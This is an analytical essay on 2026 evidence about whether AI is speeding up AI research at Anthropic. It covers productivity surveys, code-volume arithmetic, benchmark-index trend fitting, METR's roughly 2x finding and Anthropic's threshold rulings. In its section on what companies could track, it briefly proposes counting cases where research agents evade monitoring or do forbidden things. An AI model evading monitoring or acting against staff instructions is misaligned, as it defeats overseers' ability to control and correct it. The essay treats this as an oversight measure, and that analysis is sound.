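Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and companies can use them for models they haven't released. But respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. It also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

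These answers come from a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents also seem not to have made fine distinctions. METR expected people to say that replacing them without AI would take more copies of themselves than extra months of their own time, because copies have to coordinate. The answers did not clearly show this. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

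METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims and had too little information to judge two more. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. Seven people are too few to prove much, but Anthropic's 12x is a similarly large self-reported gain.

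Anthropic's own surveys have been smaller and less detailed:

| Model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 staff, in a Slack poll | 4x |
| Internal models, autumn 2026 | Staff, informally | About 12x |

The answers are rising quickly, and at least some of the rise is probably real. But Anthropic asked about productivity without making clear whether it meant time saved, value or uplift. METR suspects that staff think about the tasks they do now, including ones they would never have done by hand, and estimate how long those would take without AI. This method gives the 3.9x figure in the website example. People at METR doubted the numbers from the start. A forum post by wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk's suspicion that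 the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. This is smaller than the staff's 2x figure, but the two could be consistent, because doubling researchers' output speeds up a whole company by much less. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about AI's value, since they have to decide whether it is worth the cost.

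Anthropic has also used staff surveys to judge whether a model could replace a researcher. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic asked them whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. It reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

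In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. The survey's opening line told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading mentioned capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought both could have nudged staff towards low answers.

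Five of the 16 originally chose a higher probability. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers but did not ask the others, so the follow-up could only move the result in one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five. But one of them never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer.

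METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field. Neither kind of evidence is available for a newly built model. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. METR's most important objection was that AI could dramatically accelerate research without being able to replace anyone completely, so a survey about replacement could fail to detect the danger even if every answer were accurate.

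A similar survey followed for Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd also thought the gains in researchers' productivity were probably too small to explain how good Mythos was.

### What eight times as much code implies

It is easier to count code than to measure its value. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this would imply about how much AI speeds up researchers.

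Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work cannot replace each other. Every project needs five days of coding and five days of thinking, reading and discussion. If AI makes coding instant, the researcher finishes a project every five days instead of every ten. Research output doubles, and so does the amount of code. Research output can't rise further because each project still needs the other five days.

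Researchers who write only the code they need therefore could not write eight times as much in this case. Kwa concludes that extra code must partly substitute for other work, for example when a researcher runs more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. The other possibility is that at least three quarters of the code adds nothing, since at most two of every eight lines would be useful.

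Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the strict case.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | At most 2x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When the elasticity is 1, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The exponent is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. The other rows are close to this. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so only a huge speed-up would produce eight times as much code, and it would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. These figures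 assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times faster, the middle estimate would rise to 3.2x.

The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2023. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa estimates an uplift of only 1.8x to 2.1x if AI also helps least with the most important code.

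People also write more code of little value when writing it takes almost no effort. Kwa's example is a METR colleague's tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold rise falls to 2.7-fold and the uplift to about 1.6x. Some of Anthropic's code also goes into products, which do little to speed up research.

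Kwa's main reply is that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code cannot explain most of the rise. This answers the worry about length well but not the worry about value, because better models also make it easier to produce code nobody needs. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling old and new code and checking how much of each could be deleted without losing anything useful.

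### Converting between uplift and progress

An uplift of 2.5x does not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast. Progress also comes from larger training runs, and experiments require chips as well as researchers' time.

The calculation can also work backwards from a doubled pace to the uplift it would require. In the 81-fold example from Anthropic's policy, better methods must supply a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3) instead of a 3-fold one, so they must improve at three times their usual pace. If labour and experiment chips contribute equally to progress, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, researchers must become 3 × 3 = 9 times as productive.

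Two assumptions determine this answer. One is the share of ordinary progress that comes from methods, s, which is a half in the example. The other is the weight of labour in finding new methods, a, which is also a half. For an overall pace k times the old one, the required speed-up in methods, m, and the required uplift, u, are

m = 1 + (k − 1)/s and u = m^(1/a).

A doubled pace then requires the following uplift:

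| Weight of labour | Methods supply half of progress | Methods supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |

Cotra's range of 4x to 9x comes from squaring a two- to threefold speed-up in methods. The upper end matches the worked example. The lower end allows for the possibility that overall progress has less than doubled in speed, or that AI caused only part of the speed-up. Kwa's lower figure, about 3.5x, is for doubling progress in research alone. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

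Greenblatt used this kind of conversion to challenge the 4x productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he argued that with a labour weight of 0.55, a true 4x gain would make methods improve about 2.15 times as fast. Since he attributes two thirds of AI progress to methods, AI as a whole would progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, yet Anthropic said at the time that its acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

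Greenblatt guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55x, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he had believed the 4x figure, he would have cut his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. This is a good way to check a survey, because people probably don't fully believe a number they don't act on. But the check relied partly on Anthropic's account of its own pace, and Anthropic has since admitted that it was too late in noticing large increases in its research speed.

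Later evidence suggests that Greenblatt's estimate was too low or soon went out of date. His formula converts an uplift of 1.55x into a speed-up of only about 1.2x. By September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. On Greenblatt's assumptions, that would require an uplift of at least 2.8x. Anthropic had built several stronger models in those five months, so uplift could have risen that much.

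Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. In the table, reaching that figure requires assuming that methods supply only half of progress and that labour counts for much less than chips in finding those methods. Greenblatt considers a labour weight of 0.3 somewhat plausible, so Anthropic's claim is at the far end of the range but not absurd.

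The autumn figures make it less likely. METR found in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If AI labour caused the doubling and uplift was no more than the 12x that staff reported, the weight of labour must be at least 0.37 if methods supply two thirds of progress, or 0.44 if they supply half. If chips for experiments were also supplied faster, labour would account for less of the acceleration, which would weaken this conclusion.

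Cotra's estimate for the present is higher, at about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This effect could be very strong. Suppose that each ordinary year's worth of progress in methods makes the next year's worth take 1.5 times as much research effort, counting labour and chips together, and that hiring and new chips normally supply this increase. If methods improve three times as fast, the effort needed rises by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 times in a year, but hiring and chips still supply only 1.5 times as much. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.25. With a labour weight of a half, researcher uplift must then grow about fivefold a year just to keep up that pace. An initial uplift of 9x would have to reach 13.5x within three months.

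Cotra notes that her 10x fits surprisingly well with the 12x from Anthropic's staff, but her figure could easily be 6x or 20x with slightly different assumptions, and the staff may have been reporting time saved rather than value. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, 12x would become 5.7x to 8x. That would still be enough to double the pace under many of the assumptions in the table, though perhaps not enough to sustain it.

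If companies could measure researcher uplift well, it would be a useful leading indicator. Under Cotra's and Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2x raises the overall pace by only 20 to 30%, and 4x raises it by 50 to 75%. A company could therefore see uplift quadruple before its pace of progress doubled. It could set an early threshold at 3x, for example, and start preparing when uplift reached it. But the company would first have to decide how to measure uplift. In spring 2026, Anthropic would have been over that threshold by its staff's estimates, slightly under it by Kwa's, and only about a quarter of the way from no uplift to 3x by Greenblatt's.

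## Measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

A company can check whether its models are improving faster by scoring each new model on one scale, plotting the scores against time and looking for a bend in the line. This method doesn't rely on people's reports of their own productivity. METR used it for Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure depends on the scale, the models included and the date of the bend. Determining whether AI caused the bend requires other evidence, most of which Anthropic has kept private.

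### From many benchmarks to one number

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because models eventually saturate it. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare old and new models even when no single test suits both. Anthropic has an internal version called AECI.

An index of this kind gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is

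score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one took a hard test. The middling model links the two tests, which puts all three models on the same scale.

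The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are a problem. If k is 0.1, a model scores 88% when it is 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty, 98.2% at 40 points above, and 99.3% at 50. The last ten points of capability raise the score by about one percentage point, which a few wrongly marked questions could hide. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. AECI scores for the newest models therefore depend on a small number of hard tests.

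The index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Evaluators therefore compare slopes (points gained per year). This only works if a point near the top of the scale represents the same increase in capability as one lower down. If few models have taken the hardest tests, the data may not show whether those tests are 10 or 20 points harder than the next hardest, and choosing 20 rather than 10 could double the most recent year's gain.

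Even a steady slope on the index means fast progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that a straight line on ECI or AECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If the slope doubles, the time horizon doubles in half the time, for example in three and a half months instead of seven.

### Finding the bend

Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year for two years and 30 points in the third year. An evaluator who dates the change to the end of the second year will correctly find that the pace doubled. Dating it six months too early gives a speed-up of only 1.67 times, because it averages some of the slow period into the fast one. Dating it six months too late gives the same figure, because it includes some of the fast period in the baseline.

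Letting a computer choose the date avoids this mistake, but because scores are noisy, a search over enough dates will sometimes find a bend in a trend that has none. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting several shapes to each measure of AI capability, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with one break, and curves that steepen continuously. To choose between a straight line and a broken one, it uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. A break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 20 AI models in the data, the criterion favours the broken line only if the break reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 26%.

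The baseline matters just as much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger's running page of comments, pointed out this autumn that the industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The industry's pace in 2025 is therefore double when compared with 2023 but almost unchanged when compared with late 2024.

Combining companies' figures can also create or hide an acceleration. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

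Record scores can miss a speed-up at a company that is behind, because its gains don't affect the industry's best score until it takes the lead. This may explain why, in August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up while Anthropic's own did. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models caused the 2024 bend, and Anthropic's models had a similar bend in late 2025. Anthropic then took the lead.

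### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the data they reviewed, including benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing figures and employee surveys. They also saw detailed measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

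*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, and dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Public release dates would have been worse, because a change in how long Anthropic holds models back would look like a change in the pace of progress.

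METR took no payment for the work. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also faces a less visible pressure because it needs companies to give it access again, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access.

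The assessment compares the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. A 1.9-fold speed-up implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, so AECI rose nearly as much in the year to October 2026 as it would have in two years at the old rate.

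The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range, from 1.1x to 2.9x, comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so it is impossible to determine from the benchmarks alone whether the acceleration was small or a near-tripling.

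METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and favour the 1.4x estimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and favour the 1.9x estimate. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, its recent rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only 1.6x.

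Most of the team still settled on about 2x for well-specified tasks, relying partly on evidence that is not public. One piece of that evidence has partly come out. Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The public version of the report put the speed-up below 2x, while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2x.

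### A larger model or a faster pace

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by spring 2026, belonged to a larger class of model than the company's earlier Opus models. A larger model can raise scores once without changing how quickly they rise afterwards. For example, if a company's scores usually rise 15 points a year and a larger model adds a one-off 10 points, they will rise 25 points that year, 1.67 times the usual pace, and 15 points the year after.

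Telling a one-time jump from a lasting change requires data from later models, and the latest ones are not public. These unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate, which made it much less plausible that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9x.

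The unreleased models do not rule out a jump combined with faster progress. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, and a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. The slope was 1.69 times the old one when it started ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from Mythos. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. These two are probably versions of the public models, so they add less evidence than two separate models would.

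The acceleration also remains if Mythos is left out. The Opus models alone rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. The two rates cannot both last, because the lines would soon cross. As dprkay suggests, Anthropic may be training the smaller models on the output of the larger ones, which would let them catch up for a while. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the latest Opus model scores close to the Mythos trend line. I would not put much weight on any single redrawn line, because there are few models and their scores have large errors.

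Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out with unreleased models, because they are scored on the same tests. Training models on tasks that resemble a benchmark can raise their scores more than their usefulness. A constant amount of tuning would have little effect on the ratio between the old pace and the new one, so tuning could explain the apparent speedup only if it had increased since October 2025. Anthropic's bend also appears in the ordinary ECI, so a problem specific to the company's own index is less likely. But the public benchmarks are also mostly tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain.

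nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation for the bend. Reasoning models learn to solve problems through large amounts of reinforcement learning, and this method roughly doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but a year later. If the same method caused both bends, AI had little to do with either of them.

This is the best of the rival explanations, because it accounts for the size of the change and the same thing has already happened once. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before the bend in its trend, so Anthropic's reinforcement learning would have to have become much larger or better later that year. METR's finding on training computation does not rule this out, because a company could move computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning while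 its total computation grew at the usual rate.

A better training method should produce a steeper but straight line, as it did at OpenAI, and perhaps a return to the old slope once the easy gains are gone. *METR Time Horizons* describes such a return for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was rapid while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3. A feedback loop, by contrast, should make the line keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects that this is happening, with a speed-up of about 1.5x for much of 2026 and 2x only recently. The current data are too noisy to show whether that is right.

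### How much of it is due to AI

To find what caused an acceleration, evaluators check whether each possible cause grew faster than before. Growth at the usual rate cannot explain the acceleration, because it was already contributing to the old pace. For example, if a company has always tripled its training computation each year, tripling it again does not explain why progress sped up.

Training computation is the easiest cause to check, because companies keep records of it. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training computation would have to grow 27-fold in a year, instead of 3-fold, to double the pace on its own, and anyone with access to the records would notice that. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This is probably its firmest conclusion about causes, but it does not cover the chips that researchers use for experiments.

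Hiring is less clear. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If Anthropic moved from the bottom of that range to the top, after a year it would have a third more researchers than expected. Under the formula from the previous section, if labour and chips are equally important, methods would then improve about 15% faster and AI as a whole about 8% faster. Doubling the overall pace by hiring alone would take nine times as many researchers as expected.

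That calculation treats all researchers as equal, but a few who know how another laboratory trains its models could be worth more than a hundred ordinary hires. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring. One called it probably the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher's preferred explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted, so readers don't know what it is.

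The interviews also show how AI could be causing the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". So far, the acceleration seems to come mostly from people getting more done, which is consistent with the large productivity gains that staff report.

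METR's guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Other values within METR's uncertainty give very different answers:

| Current pace compared with the old one | AI's effect if it caused half the increase | AI's effect if it caused 80% |
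|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.14x |

The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The productivity gains staff reported at the time support this, since they were too small to double the overall pace. New tools also take time to have an effect, because researchers have to learn to use them and then finish training a model.

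This can be reconciled with a bend in October 2025 in two ways. Something else, such as better reinforcement learning, may have raised the pace first, and AI may have kept it high as that boost faded. Or the pace may have risen gradually as AI improved, and METR's method, which fits one bend, may have made the rise look sudden. Cotra takes the first view, writing that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons but that AI is probably the main reason it is still high. This is plausible, but it requires the early causes to have faded at about the time AI became useful enough to replace them, and the evidence that they did is not public.

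### What readers cannot check

METR could say whether its findings depended on evidence Anthropic redacted, but it could not publish that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes estimates of how quickly training methods are improving, intermediate measures of progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report gives no separate figures for different stages of training. Even Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, did not see the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

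An outsider can check the reported AECI trend against public models and question the statistics, as nostalgebraist and dprkay did. But anyone who accepts the 80% figure is trusting METR's judgement, and METR said that readers have to do this more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker reason to hide a rounded estimate of how much faster methods are improving, because competitors would learn from the estimate that gains exist but not how to achieve them.

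METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computation between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The result would have helped determine whether AI caused any speedup, as well as helping to judge the company's priorities, since moving chips from safety to capabilities research could speed up progress without any help from AI.

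### What companies could track

Working out a year later why AI progress sped up is difficult, but companies could make it easier by keeping records as they go. Progress in methods is the most useful thing to record, because automated research should affect it first. Every three months, a company could use its latest methods to train a small model to the same level of performance and record how much computation this took. If the computation needed used to fall by two thirds in a year and now falls by two thirds in four months, methods are improving three times as fast. A small model may not benefit from the same methods as a large one, so the company would occasionally have to repeat the test at a larger scale.

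A record of how researchers spend their time would show where bottlenecks are forming. For example, if people spend less time writing code but reviewing AI's work grows from 10% to 40% of their week, faster coding will soon stop helping. Companies could also record which experiments AI proposed or ran without human help, and how many of those led to changes in the next full training run. That count is much better evidence of automation than lines of code, because it includes only work that somebody found useful.

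Anthropic already has some data of this kind. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd that has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates assume the recent trend continues, but a company that tracks who leads its research would at least see the change coming, even if its overall pace stayed the same.

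The ratio of spending on AI for research to spending on researchers is easy to measure because companies already have the invoices. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Four more doublings would bring this to $120,000 a day. Few companies could afford to sustain that growth, even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price. Spending also measures only how much AI a company uses, not how much the company benefits, so a wasteful agent can raise it as easily as a useful one.

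Two more measures concern oversight. A company could publish how it splits computation between safety and capabilities, the check Anthropic dropped. It could also count how often its research agents evaded monitoring or did something staff had forbidden. The count would be hard to interpret because better monitoring finds more incidents, but a rise in incidents per million tasks under unchanged monitoring would be a bad sign.

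Forecast errors would measure the foreseeable period most directly. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, so the company already makes them. If it recorded its forecasts before each training run, it could later compare them with the model's actual results. If the errors grew from two months' worth of progress to six, that would show the company was getting worse at predicting its next model. It could notice this without knowing whether AI was the cause. An outside evaluator could keep the forecasts sealed and publish only the size of the errors, which would reveal little about the training methods.

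### The pace at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so the evidence about its main competitors is weaker. In nostalgebraist's analysis of ECI, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and has stayed about constant since. Anthropic's pace was slightly faster than OpenAI's before each company sped up, and is slightly faster after. If this is right, Anthropic's recent pace looks less exceptional compared with OpenAI's current pace than with its own past pace. But the analysis uses public models, and METR's work on Anthropic shows that a few unreleased models can change the results considerably.

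*My picture of the present in AI* offers guesses about how much AI speeds up each company. It suggests that Anthropic gets more engineering help from AI than OpenAI does, because Anthropic's internal models are better at the work and its staff are better at using them. It estimates a much smaller speed-up at Google DeepMind, whose models were worse at coding and research. The essay estimates that AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.15, far below what METR's October findings imply, so its ranking of the companies is more useful than its figures.

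The ranking could be wrong for Google DeepMind in particular. The essay mentions that most of Google DeepMind's staff may use Anthropic's models as part of a deal for computing power. If so, the company's research could speed up while its own models remained behind, and tests of those models would not show the speedup. An evaluator would have to ask which models the researchers use, including competitors' models.

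## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed: the rulings of 2026

Anthropic's acceleration test requires a speed-up of 2 times. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up at Anthropic of between 1.3 and 3 times, so someone at the company has to judge whether the test has been met. Anthropic decided in February, in August and on 9 November 2026 that it had not been met, then decided on 10 November that it had.

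| Date | Document | What Anthropic assessed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Announcement on Claude Opus 4.6 | One model, against the old threshold for entry-level research | Not reached, but harder to rule out |
| August | Risk Report | Its models as of 15 July, including unreleased ones | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | First amendment to its share-offering document | The company | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
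| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | One model | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Expected future models and the overall pace | Met |

### A close call in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. Anthropic was right to include Model 2 in the report, because a model can speed up its developer's research without being released.

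The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by then Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability. The company could not rule out having crossed the threshold by pointing to a test its models failed, so it had to estimate its own pace of progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the pace.

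Anthropic was less sure of its answer in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low but called a value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This criticism is fair. "Less than two" could mean 1.2, in which case the company probably has time to prepare, or 1.97, in which case it has almost none. The public statement was accurate but didn't indicate how close the figure was to two. Competitors would have learned hardly anything more from "about two, probably slightly less".

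METR did not overrule Anthropic in its review of 5 November, which found that the threshold could plausibly have been crossed by July but that the risk of catastrophe was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

A better objection to the August answer is that Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling it expects, while "not yet by a factor of 2" describes only what it had observed. Suppose the pace in July was 1.9 times the old one and was doubling with every three years' worth of progress. It would then have reached twice the old pace in about six weeks. If Anthropic's estimate was too high and the true figure was 1.6, that would have taken six and a half months, or just over two months if the pace was doubling with every year's worth of progress. A company that looked seven months ahead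 would have expected a doubling in all three cases. Whether Anthropic should have answered yes in August therefore depends on how far ahead it was looking and whether it thought the pace was still rising.

According to the Risk Report, Anthropic had also just updated two of the thresholds it was applying, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so a model that might have crossed the old threshold is below the new one. Anthropic raised the speed required by the automated research threshold in July, but the public evidence does not show whether the same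 is true there.

Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. The private estimate is a good example, since Anthropic conceded that it might have passed a factor of two, but this did not affect its public answer.

### Two answers in two days

The original share-offering document, filed on 26 October, did not include Anthropic's admission that it had noticed past accelerations late. The company added the admission a week later. By 10 November it had also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

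The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, covers a single model, while the filing of 10 November covers the direction of the company's research. Zinner points out that both findings can be true. But judging one model at a time makes little sense for the acceleration test, because the pace of progress depends on a company's whole research effort. A single model can meet the replacement test, though Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. Someone who read only the card would have learned that the newest model had not met the threshold, one day before the company told investors that the threshold had been met. Anthropic did promise in the card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

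Anthropic has not explained what changed between "may imminently meet" and "met". It told investors that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications. As Zinner notes, the filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. This makes the finding hard to check even in hindsight, because an expectation without a date can never turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic had written that it expected to reach double the old pace by March, readers could compare that forecast with the results in March.

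Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It is odd for a safety warning to reach the public through a document for investors. US securities law may help explain this, because a company can be liable for omitting important facts from such a document.

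### The case that Anthropic was late

Cotra concluded on 6 November, four days before Anthropic did, that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold. She used public documents, comparing METR's findings with the wording of the policy.

Her summary of the test includes the doubled pace and the plausible link to automation but leaves out the requirement that further acceleration seem likely. The omission weakens her case only slightly, because she goes on to argue that the acceleration could compound extremely rapidly. Her conclusion also depends on treating METR's estimate of about two as exactly two. METR considered 1.3 possible too, and at that speed the company would be well short of a doubled pace.

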